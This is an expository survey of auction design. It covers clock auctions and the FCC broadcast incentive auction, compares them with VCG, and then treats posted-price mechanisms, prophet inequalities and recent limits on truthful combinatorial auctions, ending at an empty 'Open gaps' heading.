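The economist Shengwu Li calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, at any point where a bidder might first deviate from it, the best possible result of deviating is no better than the worst possible result of following it. Honest bidding is obviously dominant in a clock auction. A seller can see this without understanding how the auctioneer sets prices, because it only has to know that its price never rises and that it can leave whenever the price falls.

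The sealed second-price auction fails the test, although honest bidding is a dominant strategy there too, because an honest bid may win nothing while a bid above the bidder's value may win at a low price. Milgrom and Segal cite laboratory experiments in which people often failed to bid honestly in second-price auctions but bid honestly when the price rose step by step.

Obvious dominance also limits collusion. If several sellers agree to bid dishonestly, the first to do so cannot gain by it, so they cannot all gain. This protection is weaker if the sellers can pay each other. For example, North could leave at 15 instead of 10 at no cost to itself, and Centre's price would then freeze at 30 instead of 20. Centre could give North part of the extra 10.

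Greedy auctions that accept the best bids first have neither property. Suppose an auction uses the square-root rule, Red values item *a* at 6, Green values item *b* at 6, and Blue bids 20 for the pair. If Red and Green bid their true values, Blue wins with a score of about 14. But if they each bid 15, they both win and pay nothing, because either bid alone would have blocked Blue. In an ascending clock auction, the price of an item never falls below what its buyer has already accepted, so Red and Green could not both gain this way.

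To accept the highest bids first without sealed bids, an auctioneer would have to start at the top and ask who values the item at 100, then at 99, and so on. A bidder with a value of 100 who answers honestly might have to pay the full 100, while one who stays silent might still win later and pay almost nothing. If the others behave the same way, the critical payment is the same in both cases, but the bidder has to understand the payment rule to see this. (Some mechanisms that combine acceptance and rejection do make honesty obviously dominant, as *Two-way Greedy* (2020) shows.)

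Clock auctions also have the practical advantage that winners reveal only that they would accept the final price, not their exact values. Another advantage is that the buyer can keep to a budget by lowering prices further until the total fits. Cancelling a VCG auction when the total exceeds a budget would give winners a reason to lie, because each could lower the others' payments by asking for more.

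### The FCC's auction

The FCC wanted to move some television channels to wireless internet use. In 2012, Congress guaranteed each station coverage on some channel, though not necessarily its current one. Because stations didn't own the right to a particular channel, they couldn't hold out for a very high price to give it up. The FCC could then buy out some stations and move the rest into fewer channels.

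Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, in *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, describe how the FCC set its prices. It gave each station a score proportional to

$$\sqrt{\text{population reached} \times \text{number of stations it could interfere with}}$$

and multiplied the score by a base price that started at $900 and fell by at least 5% each round. The highest-scoring station had a score of a million, so its opening price was $900 million. Stations that interfere with many others are hard to fit in, so the FCC offered them more to encourage them to sell. It offered less to stations with small audiences because they would probably accept less.

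The FCC had to find room for all but 175 of the 2,990 US and Canadian stations while satisfying more than a million interference constraints. Before lowering a station's price, it had to check that the station could still fit alongside all those that had left the auction and so would stay on air. The auction needed about 75,000 such checks. Each is an NP-hard problem, but in practice far easier than finding the most valuable set of stations to keep on air. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*, report that they could not solve even one nationwide optimisation exactly in weeks on powerful computer clusters.

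*Deep Optimization For Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2018) describes SATFC, the program that did the checks. It only had to work well on subsets of the same stations with the same constraints. Its developers took problems from auctions that the FCC had simulated and used a search procedure to tune a design with 191 adjustable settings, which produced a set of eight algorithms that run in parallel. The program also takes advantage of each check adding just one station to a set that already fits. In simulations, more than 97% of the checks for the main television band could be solved by finding a free channel for the new station without moving any others. SATFC solved 96% of the rest within a minute, compared with 80% for the best existing solver of the same type and less than half for two leading commercial optimisation packages.

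The FCC allowed each check one minute, so that it could complete at least two rounds per working day. If the program ran out of time, the FCC treated the answer as "no" and froze the station's price. This rule can never leave a station without a channel, because only stations with a confirmed place can leave the auction. Bidders also still do best by bidding honestly, which is true however the auctioneer chooses which prices to lower. The only drawback is that the FCC may overpay for a station or buy one that it could have kept on air.

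VCG has no such safe answer, since even a 1% error in one of its totals can make the prices useless. According to Leyton-Brown and colleagues, the approximations they could compute might have mispriced a station by several orders of magnitude, so honest bidding could have been far from optimal for the station.

In the end, the FCC paid stations about $10 billion for 14 channels and sold the cleared spectrum for $19.8 billion.

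### The comparison with VCG

Nobody can compute VCG for the whole country, so Milgrom and Segal report simulations of 202 stations in and around New York City, one of the most crowded parts of the US. The task was to clear 21 channels. They drew five sets of station values from a statistical model and assumed that each station had its own owner and bid honestly.

| | FCC clock auction compared with VCG | Average |
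|---|---|---|
| Value of the stations removed | 0.8% to 10% higher | 5% higher |
| Payments to stations | 14% to 30% lower | 24% lower |
| Computing time | 1.5 processor-hours, against more than 90 processor-days for VCG | |

Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown later ran a larger comparison with 20 sets of values and 218 stations, and found almost the same averages, 4.8% and 24%.

The 5% is a share of the value removed from the air. The 202 stations were worth $13.3 billion in total. If the best choice removed stations worth $2 billion, a 5% loss would be $100 million, which is less than 1% of the $11.3 billion left on air. Newman and colleagues prefer the stricter measure because the value left on air includes many large stations that were never likely to sell. Measured against that value, any auction that keeps those stations looks nearly perfect, even if it removes far more than it needs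 to.

It may seem odd that the buyer pays less for a worse allocation. The three stations along the road show how this happens. North is still worth 10 and South 3, and only Centre's value varies:

| Centre's value | VCG buys | VCG pays | Clock auction buys | Clock auction pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Centre | 13 | Centre | 20 |
| 19 | North and South | 25 | Centre | 20 |
| 24 | North and South | 35 | North and South | 24 |

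VCG pays each winner its value plus the full saving that its participation makes possible. When Centre is worth 19, buying North and South instead saves 6. The saving requires both, so VCG pays each its value plus 6, for a total of 16 + 9 = 25. The clock auction makes the wrong choice in this case, but it does not pay for the same saving twice.

When Centre is worth 24, the two auctions buy the same stations, but VCG pays 35, even though Centre would have sold for anything above 24. The clock auction pays North and South 12 each, because Centre left when its own offer was 24. In the first row, the clock auction makes the right choice but pays more than VCG. The simulations suggest that this is less common, at least around New York.

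### The whole country

The regional comparison may be too favourable, because the checks are harder nationwide. In the 218-station simulations, replacing SATFC with PicoSAT, an existing solver, made almost no difference. Nationwide, PicoSAT solved 99.77% of the checks and SATFC solved 99.90%, but the auction with PicoSAT cost 50% more and removed 43% more value. A program that tried to add each new station without moving any others solved 98% of the checks, but the auction cost three and a half times as much. A few failed checks can be very expensive because a price that freezes early stays high.

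Newman and colleagues have since simulated many variations of the national auction with up to 1,813 stations. They used two models of station values, one based on station sales and financial data and the other on the bids the FCC published two years after the auction. The ranges below mainly reflect differences between the models and between versions of the auction.

| Change to the auction | Average cost | Average value removed |
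|---|---|---|
| Best existing solver instead of SATFC | 22% to 45% higher | 22% to 45% higher |
| The FCC's rule for choosing how much to clear, instead of knowing the right amount from the start | 4% to 50% higher | 5% to 26% higher |
| No option for stations to move to a lower-quality band | 23% to 32% higher | 5% to 12% higher |

More computing time would not have helped much. Allowing up to an hour per round for the checks, and running them in parallel, changed cost and value by only about 1%.

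The rule for choosing how much spectrum to clear was a bigger problem. The FCC first tried to clear 21 channels, which would have cost $86.4 billion, but wireless companies offered only $23.5 billion. It kept lowering the target and resuming the auction until sales covered the costs in the fourth stage. Stations that had left the auction in earlier stages kept their guaranteed places on the air, although the auction had chosen them to fit into fewer channels. With more channels available, a different set of stations would often have been better.

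Newman and colleagues suggest selling to the wireless companies first, then stopping each attempt to buy as soon as its cost exceeds the revenue. In their simulations, this came within about 1% of an auction that started with the right target. In the real auction, the first attempt went on for a month, but under this rule it would have ended in its first round, when the frozen prices already totaled more than $50 billion.

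Stations could also accept a smaller payment to move to a lower-quality band instead of going off air. This option saved the FCC money in the simulations but made the auction less simple. Honest bidding was no longer obviously best, because a station might gain by asking to move before space ran out. The simulations assumed that every station chose its most profitable option in each round. In the actual auction, only 13% of the bids to move to the better of the two lower bands succeeded, so some stations may have had good reason to ask earlier.

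Whether the FCC's price formula costs less than offering every station the same price depends on the value model. The uniform price cost nearly 50% more than the formula under the model based on financial data, but 12% less under the model based on bids. Both comparisons with VCG used only the financial model, so the 24% saving might be smaller if station values follow the bid-based model.

### Owners of several stations

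All these simulations also assumed that each station had a separate owner, and honesty is obviously best only for a bidder with a single station. Suppose three stations worth 10, 8 and 6 all interfere with each other, and one channel is left. The price for each station starts at 30 and falls. At 10, the station worth 10 leaves the auction and takes the channel, and the other two sell for 10 each. If one company owns those two, it earns 20 for stations worth 14, a profit of 6. If the company instead keeps the station worth 8 out of the auction, that station takes the only channel and the prices of the other two freeze at 30. The company then sells its remaining station for 30, a profit of 24.

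Many companies owned several stations, and according to Milgrom and Segal, investors bought more after the design was largely complete. Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, estimated that withholding stations in this way could raise total payments by 13.5% to 42.4%. The upper end of that range is larger than the average saving over VCG. Under VCG, these owners would still have done best by bidding truthfully if they could report a value for every combination of their stations, but the FCC could not have computed the VCG outcome.

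Milgrom and Segal defend the choice by saying that the auction needed hundreds of small broadcasters to take part. Most had no more than one station to sell in any market and were unlikely to hire expensive advisers. An earlier version of the Doraszelski study suggested limiting which stations an owner could enter, which would have reduced the problem while keeping the clock auction.

### What clock auctions can guarantee

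The simulations are weak evidence about other markets, where the loss can be much larger. Suppose one central station interferes with 100 others that do not interfere with each other, and the auctioneer always offers it 10 times as much as each of the others. If the central station is worth 9.9, one of the others is worth 1 and the remaining 99 are worth nothing, the auction removes the central station and loses 9.9 instead of 1. If the central station is worth 10.1 and the others are worth 1 each, the auction removes all 100 of them and loses 100 instead of 10.1. Any other fixed multiple makes one of these two cases worse. The square-root rule makes the same compromise, and the worst-case loss again grows with the square root of the number of stations the central one interferes with.

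When a clock auction is used to sell goods, prices rise and the auctioneer has to discard the weakest bids first. *Two-way Greedy* points out that this works as well as accepting the strongest bids first in some problems, but can be much worse in others, even simple matching problems, because the auctioneer only learns how much a group of buyers values the goods by raising their prices, which drives some of them away.

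Suppose an auctioneer can serve either one large buyer with a value of 1.01 or a group of 100 small buyers with values of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100. The group is worth 5.19 in total, but it pays at most 1 at any common price. At a price of 1/10, for example, only ten members stay in. The *water-filling auction* provisionally selects the allowed set of buyers with the highest total price, and raises the lowest price among the other buyers. Here the whole group eventually drops out and the auction serves the large buyer, which achieves 19% of the optimum.

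Gkatzelis, Schoepflin and Tan (2024), in *Clock Auctions Augmented with Unreliable Advice*, report that the water-filling auction always comes within a factor of $2(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n)$ of the optimum for $n$ bidders. That guarantees about 10% of the optimum with 100 bidders and 7% with 1,000. The factor grows logarithmically with $n$, and without information about the bidders' values, no deterministic clock auction can do much better, even with unlimited computing power.

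Clock auctions can do much better when the auctioneer has information about the buyers. Gkatzelis and colleagues give the auctioneer a prediction, for example from machine learning, of which set of buyers is best. If the prediction is right, their auction can come as close to the optimum as the designer likes. If it is wrong, the auction still loses at most a factor of order $\log n$, though the constant grows as the designer demands more accuracy. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2025) shows that knowing the distributions of values, or choosing prices at random, reduces the factor to order $\log\log k$, where $k$ is the number of largest possible sets of buyers that the auctioneer can serve together. For a billion such sets, $\log\log k$ is only about 5 (in base 2).

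Clock auctions can guarantee a buyer with a fixed budget a constant share of the value it could get if it knew every seller's cost, when the buyer may choose any set of sellers it can afford and knows what each set is worth to it. *Deterministic Budget-Feasible Clock Auctions* (2021) established this for submodular values without using randomness. According to *Repeated Descent* (2026), the guarantee had reached 21% (a factor of 4.75) by 2022. *Compensation Design* (2026) reports that Han and Lu improved it to 26% (a factor of 3.798) in 2025, for submodular values that never fall as the buyer acquires more. That is the best known guarantee for any truthful mechanism in this setting, including randomised and sealed-bid ones, so using the simpler format does not currently weaken the worst-case guarantee. *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions*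 (2026) adds a clock auction for buyers who care about welfare, in which total payments never exceed either the budget or the value of what the buyer gets.

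## Truthful auctions of many different items: posted prices and proven limits

Greedy and clock auctions rely on each bidder wanting only one thing. When bidders value many different bundles, the best deterministic truthful mechanisms so far are maximal-in-range, and with 1,000 items they guarantee only about 1% to 10% of the optimal welfare. A seller who knows the distribution of the buyers' valuations can often secure 50% with the much simpler format of putting a price on every item and letting the buyers choose.

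### One item and one price

Suppose a seller has one item and the buyers arrive one at a time. Their values are independent, and the seller knows the distribution of each buyer's value but not the order of arrival. The seller posts a single price, and the first buyer willing to pay it takes the item. The benchmark is the average of the highest value among the buyers, which a second-price auction would achieve if all the buyers were present at once.

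Setting the price at half the average highest value guarantees at least half of this benchmark. This result is called the *prophet inequality*, after the prophet in the earlier gambling example who knew every prize in advance.

For example, suppose Red values the item at 40, and Blue values it at either 100 or 0, with equal probability. The highest value is 100 half the time and 40 otherwise, so it averages 70, and the price is half that, 35.

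| Price | Average welfare if Red comes first | Average welfare if Blue comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 (Red always buys) | 70 (Red buys only if Blue does not) |
| 60 | 50 (only Blue ever buys) | 50 (only Blue ever buys) |

The price of 35 achieves 57% of the benchmark in the worse order and all of it in the better one.

To prove the general result, let $p$ be the price and $q$ the probability that the item sells. Welfare is the seller's revenue plus the buyers' profits. Revenue averages $qp$. A buyer with value $v_i$ who finds the item unsold makes a profit of $v_i-p$, or zero if that is negative. The item stays unsold to the end with probability $1-q$, so every buyer finds it unsold with at least that probability, whatever the buyer's own value. The buyers' total profit therefore averages at least

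$$(1-q)\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\max(v_i-p,\,0)\big]\;\ge\;(1-q)\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i v_i\big]-p\Big)\;=\;(1-q)\,p.$$

Adding the revenue gives at least $p$, half the benchmark. The revenue is high if the item sells often, and if it rarely sells, most buyers had the chance to buy it.

No price can guarantee more. If two buyers arrive one after the other, and their values match the two prizes in the gambling example, every price yields an average value of at most 1, while the highest value averages almost 2.

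The *median price*, at which the item sells with probability exactly 1/2, gives the same guarantee. At this price $p$, revenue is $p/2$ and the buyers' profit is at least half of $\mathbb{E}[\max_i v_i]-p$, so the two add up to at least half the benchmark. With Red and Blue, any price between 40 and 100 is a median price. A median price is also much easier to learn from data.

### A price for every item

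*Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices* (Feldman, Gravin and Lucier, 2014) extended the result to many items and XOS buyers. An XOS buyer has several price lists and values a bundle at the highest total that any of them gives it, so the seller can calculate each item's contribution to the optimal welfare. For a given set of valuations, the seller finds the best allocation and, for each winner, the list that gives the winner's bundle its value. An item's contribution is its entry on that list. The seller prices each item at half its average contribution over all the valuations the buyers might have.

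Suppose there are two items, *a* and *b*. Red can use only one of them and values *a* at 10 and *b* at 8. Blue is equally likely to want only *a*, at 20, or only *b*, at 6.

| Blue wants | Best allocation | Contribution of *a* | Contribution of *b* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, for 20 | Blue gets *a*, Red gets *b* | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| *b*, for 6 | Red gets *a*, Blue gets *b* | 10 | 6 | 16 |
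| Average | | 15 | 7 | 22 |

The prices are therefore 7.50 for *a* and 3.50 for *b*. If Blue comes first, the buyers reach the best allocation in both cases. If Red comes first, Red buys *b*, because it gives a profit of 4.50 and *a* gives 2.50. Half the time Blue then buys *a*, and the total value is 28. Otherwise Blue finds *b* gone, and the total is 8. The average is then 18, which is 82% of the optimum and above the guaranteed 50%.

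The proof uses the same accounting as before, item by item. In a hypothetical strategy, each arriving buyer draws invented valuations for all the others from their distributions and finds the best allocation for those valuations and its own true one. It then buys whatever is left of its share, skipping items that cost more than they contribute. Real buyers choose their favourite bundle, so they do at least as well as this. If item $j$ sells with probability $q_j$, it is still available when each buyer arrives with probability at least $1-q_j$. Because the invented valuations are independent of what has already sold, the item contributes at least $(1-q_j)p_j$ on average to the buyers' profits. Revenue from the item adds $q_jp_j$, so the total is at least $p_j$ for each item, and the prices add up to half the optimal welfare.

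This works for XOS buyers because the items that are left are still worth at least the amounts on the list. With complements, losing one item can make the rest worthless. Suppose a bundle buyer values 100 items at 100 but only as a complete set, and a single-item buyer values any one of them at 1.01. If the prices add up to at most 100, some item costs at most 1. The single-item buyer takes it if they arrive first, and the remaining items are then worthless to the bundle buyer. If the prices add up to more than 100, the bundle buyer never buys. Item prices therefore achieve only about 1% of the optimum in the worse arrival order, even if the seller knows both valuations exactly. In general, Feldman and colleagues guarantee a share of order $1/k$ of the optimum, where $k$ measures how many items can complement each other, and no item prices can do much better.

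Posted prices are dominant-strategy truthful, because a buyer cannot influence the prices it faces. No group of buyers can coordinate to make all its members better off. The 50% guarantee holds even if an adversary watches the purchases and decides which buyer comes next.

To compute the contributions, the seller has to find the best allocation for many possible sets of valuations, which is NP-hard. The seller can use an approximation algorithm instead, and the prices guarantee half of the welfare that algorithm achieves. For submodular buyers, an algorithm that achieves 63% of the optimal welfare gives a guarantee of about 32%. Unlike in VCG, the approximation doesn't undermine truthfulness, because the seller runs the algorithm before any real buyer reports anything. The buyers still have to find their favourite bundles, which, as noted earlier, can also be NP-hard.

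### Many copies of each item

When a theatre sells tickets for a single screening, one well-chosen price approaches the optimum as the number of seats grows. Huang (2026) proved in *How Many Prices Suffice?* that this fails when there are many different items, such as screenings. However many copies of each item there are, fixed prices in some markets cannot secure noticeably more than 50% of the optimum. When one screening sells out, its customers move to the others, so a price that suits one order of arrival can be badly wrong for another.

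These markets need a number of different items that is exponential in the number of copies. With 1,000 different items and 1,000 copies of each, the loss is only about 8%, ignoring constants. More flexible prices also help. For buyers who each want one item, and with many copies of everything, the results are:

| Pricing rule | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|
| One price per item | 50% |
| Two prices per item, the higher one after a set number of copies has sold | 69% |
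| Any number of prices per item, rising as its copies sell | At least 73%, and no rule of this kind can exceed 83% |
| Prices that respond to the stock of every item and to the next buyer's distribution | Close to 100% |

Adding one more price to each item thus gains 19 percentage points, which is most of what a rising schedule is known to offer.

### Subadditive buyers

Subadditive valuations also rule out complements in the ordinary sense, but they need not come from price lists, so the proof for XOS buyers does not carry over. The best known item prices for subadditive buyers guarantee a share of the optimum of order $1/\log\log m$. *Efficient Algorithms for Online Subadditive Combinatorial Allocations* (MacRury, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method that guarantees almost 1/6 (17%) of the optimum. Correa and Cristi had proved in 2023 that a method with this guarantee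 exists, but did not know how to compute it quickly.

The method assigns items as buyers arrive. Each buyer has a tentative bundle and competes for the items in it with random scores. Suppose the buyer's scores have the same distribution as the highest of its rivals' scores. Then, ties aside, the set of items it wins has the same distribution as the set it loses. Together the two sets make up the bundle, so by subadditivity their values add up to at least the bundle's value, and the buyer keeps at least half of that value on average. When buyers arrive in turn, each buyer has to beat two independent sets of rival scores, so the guaranteed share falls to a third. Going from this comparison to the actual sale loses another factor of 2.

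MacRury and colleagues do not present this as a truthful mechanism, but *Generalized Prophet Inequalities for Online Auctions* (2026) cites a general reduction that turns any prophet inequality into posted prices, which would make the sale truthful. The reduction does not guarantee a single price for each item, and whether such prices can secure a constant share for subadditive buyers is still open.

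### Learning prices from samples

Sellers rarely know the exact distributions of buyers' valuations. Feldman and colleagues also estimate their prices from sampled valuations, but this limits the loss to a fixed amount instead of a share of the optimal welfare. If the highest possible value of any bundle is 1, their formula requires about 370,000 samples per item to keep the total error below 0.1 with 10 items and 100 buyers. This guarantees nothing if the optimal welfare averages only 0.1. Sampling is difficult because an item's average contribution may come mostly from rare, very high values that no moderately sized sample contains.

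Median prices avoid this problem, because rare values hardly affect how often an item sells. Dütting and colleagues proved in 2024 that for XOS buyers there are prices at which every item sells with probability 1/2, and that a seller can use such prices to secure almost half of the optimum with a number of samples polynomial in the size of the market. They had no polynomial-time algorithm for finding these prices. Changing one price changes the demand for the other items, so the seller cannot adjust each price separately.

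Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*, solved this in October 2026. Their mechanism works as follows:

1. Use a few samples to find a plausible range of prices, and divide it into a grid in which each price is slightly higher than the one before.
2. For each item, keep a probability for every price on the grid. In each training round, take one sample of every buyer's valuation and simulate the sale with prices drawn from the current probabilities.
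3. For each item, find the highest price at which it would have sold in the simulation, and adjust its probabilities to correct prices that sell too often or too rarely.
4. After training, pick one round at random, draw prices from that round's probabilities, and post them to the real buyers.

The proof's welfare guarantee weakens only if items sell too often at low prices and also too rarely at high prices, so the training only has to prevent this combination. Items do not have to sell exactly half the time at every price.

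The mechanism guarantees a share of $1/2-\varepsilon$ in polynomial time, using on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}\log(\log m/\varepsilon)$ samples. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, going from 1,000 items to a million requires only about 14% more samples. The mechanism also improves on the 32% guarantee for submodular buyers, because the seller never has to compute a good allocation. A single sample from each buyer's distribution is enough for a share of order $1/\log\log m$.

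This needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, unlike learning prices for revenue. A seller who wants to maximize welfare can charge nothing to the buyer described earlier, whose value is almost always zero but occasionally enormous.

Two of the requirements are hard to meet in practice. The seller must know the order in which the buyers will arrive, and each sample must be a complete valuation, enough to work out what the buyer would choose at any prices. An ordinary sales record shows only what someone bought at the prices at the time.

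### Random sampling without any distribution

If the seller knows nothing about the distribution, the bidders can supply the information themselves. The danger is that they will shade their answers to get lower prices. Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla (2020), in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions*, avoid this by making sure that no bidder's answers affect its own prices. With 1,000 items, their auction runs like this:

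1. Use a random sample of the bidders to estimate the highest value that anyone places on all the items together.
2. Give every item 32 candidate prices, most of them twice the one before.
3. Assign the remaining bidders at random to six groups, one for each of six rounds, and choose at random which round will count.
4. In each of the first five rounds, offer every item to that round's group at the middle of its remaining candidate prices. The bidders choose in turn. If an item sells, discard the lower half of its candidates, and otherwise discard the upper half.
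5. In the last round, offer each item to the last group at the only price it has left.

Only one round determines who gets what, and the others are practice. Each bidder answers one question: which bundle it wants at the prices offered. Answering honestly is a dominant strategy however the random choices turn out, so the auction is universally truthful.

For XOS bidders, the auction guarantees a share of order $1/(\log\log m)^2$. Roughly, the bidder who should get an item has a one in six chance of being in the right group, and that group's round has a one in six chance of counting. These two factors alone reduce the guarantee to about 3%. Selling everything as a single lot would guarantee as much with 30 bidders. For subadditive bidders, the guarantee is smaller by a further factor of order $\log\log m$, because even the best known item prices work less well for them.

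Rubinstein and Singla removed one of the two factors for XOS bidders, which improves the guarantee to order $1/\log\log m$. They take the bidders in random order, use half of them to estimate the scale of the values, and divide the rest into on the order of $\log\log m$ blocks. Some blocks are used to train the prices, as in the mechanism above, one block gets to buy, and the auction ignores the other blocks. With some probability the seller instead offers everything as a single lot, in case one bidder accounts for most of the value.

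This is the latest step in a series that began twenty years ago. In Dobzinski (2016), in *Breaking the Logarithmic Barrier for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Bidders*, the factor fell below $\log m$ for the first time. The table gives the factors for submodular bidders, with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored:

| Year | Factor | With 1,000 items | With a million items |
|---|---|---|---|
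| 2006 | $\log^2 m$ | 99 | 397 |
| 2007 | $\log m\,\log\log m$ | 33 | 86 |
| 2012 | $\log m$ | 10 | 20 |
| 2016 | $\sqrt{\log m}$ | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 2019 | $(\log\log m)^3$ | 36 | 80 |
| 2020 | $(\log\log m)^2$ | 11 | 19 |
| 2026 | $\log\log m$ | 3.3 | 4.3 |

By these formulas, the 2019 and 2020 results give worse guarantees than the 2016 result for any auction that could ever take place. The 2020 formula beats the 2016 one only if the number of items has nearly 20,000 digits. The constants could change the comparison, but these results are better evidence of what is possible in principle than of which auction to run.

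All these mechanisms ask bidders which bundle they would buy at given prices. A truthful mechanism that only asks what particular bundles are worth must lose a factor that grows like a power of $m$, even with submodular bidders. The type of question therefore makes a large difference, but asking bidders what they would buy can leave them with the hard computation. Dobzinski found an exception for bidders whose item values add up until the total reaches a budget. Their favourite bundle is NP-hard to find in general, but not at the kind of prices that this mechanism offers.

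### What truthfulness costs

The table shows how much performance is lost by requiring truthfulness. It compares the best deterministic truthful mechanisms with the best algorithms for bidders who always tell the truth, using figures from Qiu and from *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders* (Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang, 2025). Both columns of factors allow communication polynomial in $m$, and the last column omits constants.

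| Valuations | Best algorithm, ignoring incentives | Best deterministic truthful mechanism known | Shares with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | order $\sqrt m$ | order $m/\log m$ | 3% and 1% |
| Subadditive | 2 | order $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | 50% and 10% |
| XOS | 1.58 | order $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | 63% and 10% |
| Submodular | slightly below 1.58 | order $\sqrt{m/\log m}$ | 63% and 10% |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | 100% and 100% |

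Researchers have proved that the algorithms are optimal, at least up to constant factors, except for submodular valuations, where the best possible factor lies between 1.23 and 1.58. Nobody has shown that a deterministic truthful mechanism for many bidders must do worse than an algorithm, so the gap between the two may be due as much to a lack of ideas as to the truthfulness requirement.

The only proven gaps of this kind concern small auctions or special mixtures of bidders. One is for two XOS bidders, and another is for three bidders who are each either subadditive or single-minded. In the three-bidder case, no deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication can guarantee more than 37%. When there are few enough bidders, an algorithm can guarantee 50% by trying every way of serving the single-minded bidders and dividing the remaining items among the others.

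Qiu and colleagues found that the same gap does not extend to large auctions, because algorithms also do worse there. With many bidders of both kinds, no algorithm with polynomial communication can guarantee much more than 33%, so a 37% limit on truthful mechanisms no longer shows that they do worse than algorithms. The limit on algorithms is surprising at first, since a single-minded bidder can describe its whole valuation in one line.

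A similar construction with XOS bidders shows how single-minded bidders make it hard to find a good allocation. The items form a grid. Each XOS bidder wants certain combinations of items from its own row, and each single-minded bidder wants one entire column. A small set of columns would satisfy every XOS bidder and leave the other columns for the single-minded bidders, but finding that set takes exponential communication.

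### Qiu's limits for dominant strategies

Much stronger limits hold if honesty must be a dominant strategy. In October 2026, Qiu proved three of them for deterministic mechanisms that use at most $2^\gamma$ bits of communication and in which honest bidders never make a loss and the auctioneer never pays them.

| Valuations | The approximation factor is at least of order |
|---|---|
| General | $m/\gamma$ |
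| XOS | $(m/\gamma)^{1/5}$ |
| Gross substitutes | $(m/\gamma)^{1/7}$ |

The limit for general valuations is tight, because the Qiu and Weinberg mechanism that sells items in chunks is dominant-strategy truthful and achieves it. The same limit was already known for deterministic truthful mechanisms that are maximal-in-range, for those that query only the values of particular bundles, and, under standard assumptions, for those that run in polynomial time. A better deterministic mechanism for general valuations must therefore lack all four properties.

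The result for gross substitutes is more surprising, because VCG is truthful there and needs only modest communication. For dominant-strategy mechanisms with polynomial communication, Dobzinski and colleagues had ruled out only achieving the exact optimum. Qiu's theorem rules out guaranteeing even a constant share of the optimum as the number of items grows.

Both results depend on the auction having several rounds. In a sealed-bid auction, VCG is dominant-strategy truthful for any valuations, but each bidder has to send its whole valuation, which can be exponentially long even for gross substitutes. To save communication, the auctioneer asks questions that depend on earlier answers, which lets bidders react to each other.

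Suppose Alice's valuation determines whether her first message is X or Y. Bob plans to act as if he barely wants a certain item if she sends X, and as if he values it very highly if she sends Y. If Alice's true valuation calls for Y, she gets nothing by being honest but would get the item at a low price by sending X, so honesty is not a dominant strategy. Plans like Bob's are called *contingent strategies*. The bidders in the earlier example, who bid 9 only if the first bid is exactly 10, also use them.

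A mechanism can protect Alice in two ways. It can guarantee her a good result after an honest message, whatever Bob does next, or it can make Bob commit himself before he hears her message. In both cases, the later rounds can make little use of what the bidders said earlier. Qiu turns this into a proof in four steps:

1. Add an extra item that every bidder values. Find the first round in which some bidder, say Alice, sends different messages for two similar valuations.
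2. If Bob could send the same message in that round whether the extra item was worth little or a great deal to him, he could use the strategy above against Alice. So every other bidder's message must reveal something about how much it values the extra item.
3. As a bidder's value for the extra item rises, its message must therefore change at some point. A bidder just below that point could send the other message at almost no cost, and the others could punish it for not doing so. Honesty is dominant only if the honest message already guarantees the bidder nearly as much.
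4. An outsider who reads only the messages from this round can work out what each bidder is sure to get, and can use this to find a good allocation. A good dominant-strategy mechanism therefore yields a good algorithm with a single round of messages.

Single-round algorithms with short messages do badly on certain auctions in which every bidder has an exponentially long list of bundles that it might value highly. The bidders belong to groups, and almost all the welfare comes from giving one special bundle per group to the only member who values it. The bidders don't know which bundle is the special one, so they would have to report which bundles on their whole list they value, and that doesn't fit in a short message.

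To make step 3 work for gross substitutes and XOS valuations, Qiu must also show that the guarantee is large, not just positive. The bidders in the single-round algorithm double their values for a few randomly chosen bundles. A short message cannot specify which ones, so it usually does not rule out that the special bundle is among them. The mechanism therefore has to give the bidder a good enough outcome that a bidder with the doubled value would not gain by lying.

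None of this applies to mechanisms that are merely truthful. Truthfulness only protects Alice against bidders who follow some true valuation. Bob's reaction to X is honest for a bidder who does not care about the item, and his reaction to Y is honest for one who badly wants it, but no single valuation would produce both reactions. VCG can therefore be truthful without protecting Alice against such behaviour. How much a seller should worry about it depends on the bidders, since a rival who wants to punish someone for a particular bid might well act this way.

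The theorems describe how the loss grows and don't directly apply to auctions of realistic size. For gross substitutes, the constants in the proof are so large that it rules out nothing until there are more than $10^{20}$ items. Qiu obtained the results with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Pro, which largely produced a two-bidder version of the lower bound. Qiu then generalized it.

### Randomisation and two bidders

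The limits in the table apply to deterministic mechanisms. The random-sampling auctions are dominant-strategy truthful for every outcome of their coin flips, and they reduce the loss for XOS bidders from a power of $m$ to order $\log\log m$. But Qiu shows that randomised mechanisms that are truthful in this sense need exponential communication to guarantee 99.99% of the optimum, even for two bidders with a simple kind of gross-substitutes valuation.

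Dividing the items at random between two bidders guarantees 50%. Qiu's paper also gives the first truthful mechanism with polynomial communication that beats this for two submodular bidders, guaranteeing 61.8%. The mechanism gives away some of the items at random, then asks both bidders how much value each remaining item would add to what they already have. The bidder who reports the higher value may buy the item at the value the other bidder reported.

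The two parts make up for each other's weaknesses. If a bundle is worth nearly the sum of its items' values, the reported figures are good prices and the right bidder buys each item. If the items are close substitutes, the prices can be far too high. Suppose two bidders each want just one of ten identical items and value it at 1. Both report 1 for every item, so every price is 1 and nobody gains by buying. But a random division almost certainly gives each bidder at least one item.

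### Open gaps

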